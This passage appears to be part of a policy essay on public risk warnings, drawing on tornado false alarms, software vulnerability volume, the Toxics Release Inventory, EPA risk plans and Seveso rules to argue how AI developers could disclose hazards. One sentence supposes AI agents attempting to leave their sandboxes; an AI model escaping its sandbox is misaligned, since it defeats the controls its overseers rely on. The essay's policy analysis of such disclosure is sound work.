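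Repeated false alarms do harm, apparently because people take later warnings less seriously. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which were then false alarms, with the casualties that followed. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

System administrators face the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers and companies published about 40,000 software flaws in 2024, and an administrator who treated every one as an emergency would have no time for other work. Public notices of every attempt by an AI agent to leave a sandbox would add to the warnings they have to sort through.

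Publishing information can also change what companies do, even if no resident acts on it. In 1988, just before the first figures from the Toxics Release Inventory became public, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent. EPA judged in 2000 that publishing companies' risk plans would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents.

EPA now worries that public pressure may lead companies to fix what residents complain about before the hazards that their own engineers consider worst. If a company must publish the safety recommendations it has rejected, its engineers may avoid writing their advice down as recommendations. An AI developer's staff would have the same temptation if every risk assessment went straight onto the company's website. California's approach partly avoids this, because companies publish summaries and must keep the full documents,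 but it works only if an official sometimes reads the full versions.

One stated purpose of the Seveso information is to reassure people that the operator understands the risks and manages them properly. That goal can conflict with teaching people what to do. A company that wants its neighbours to feel safe has a reason to say more about its safeguards than about the siren. AI developers have the same reason to describe their safeguards without mentioning that they could fail. An authority could reduce the conflict by writing the instructions itself and leaving the company to describe its plant or model.

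The evidence needed for a warning should depend on what people would have to do in response. Checking activity records takes administrators about an hour, so a developer could reasonably ask them to do it on a suspicion. Disconnecting a hospital from its suppliers could delay treatment, so whoever asks for that should have good evidence and be ready to say when the hospital can reconnect.
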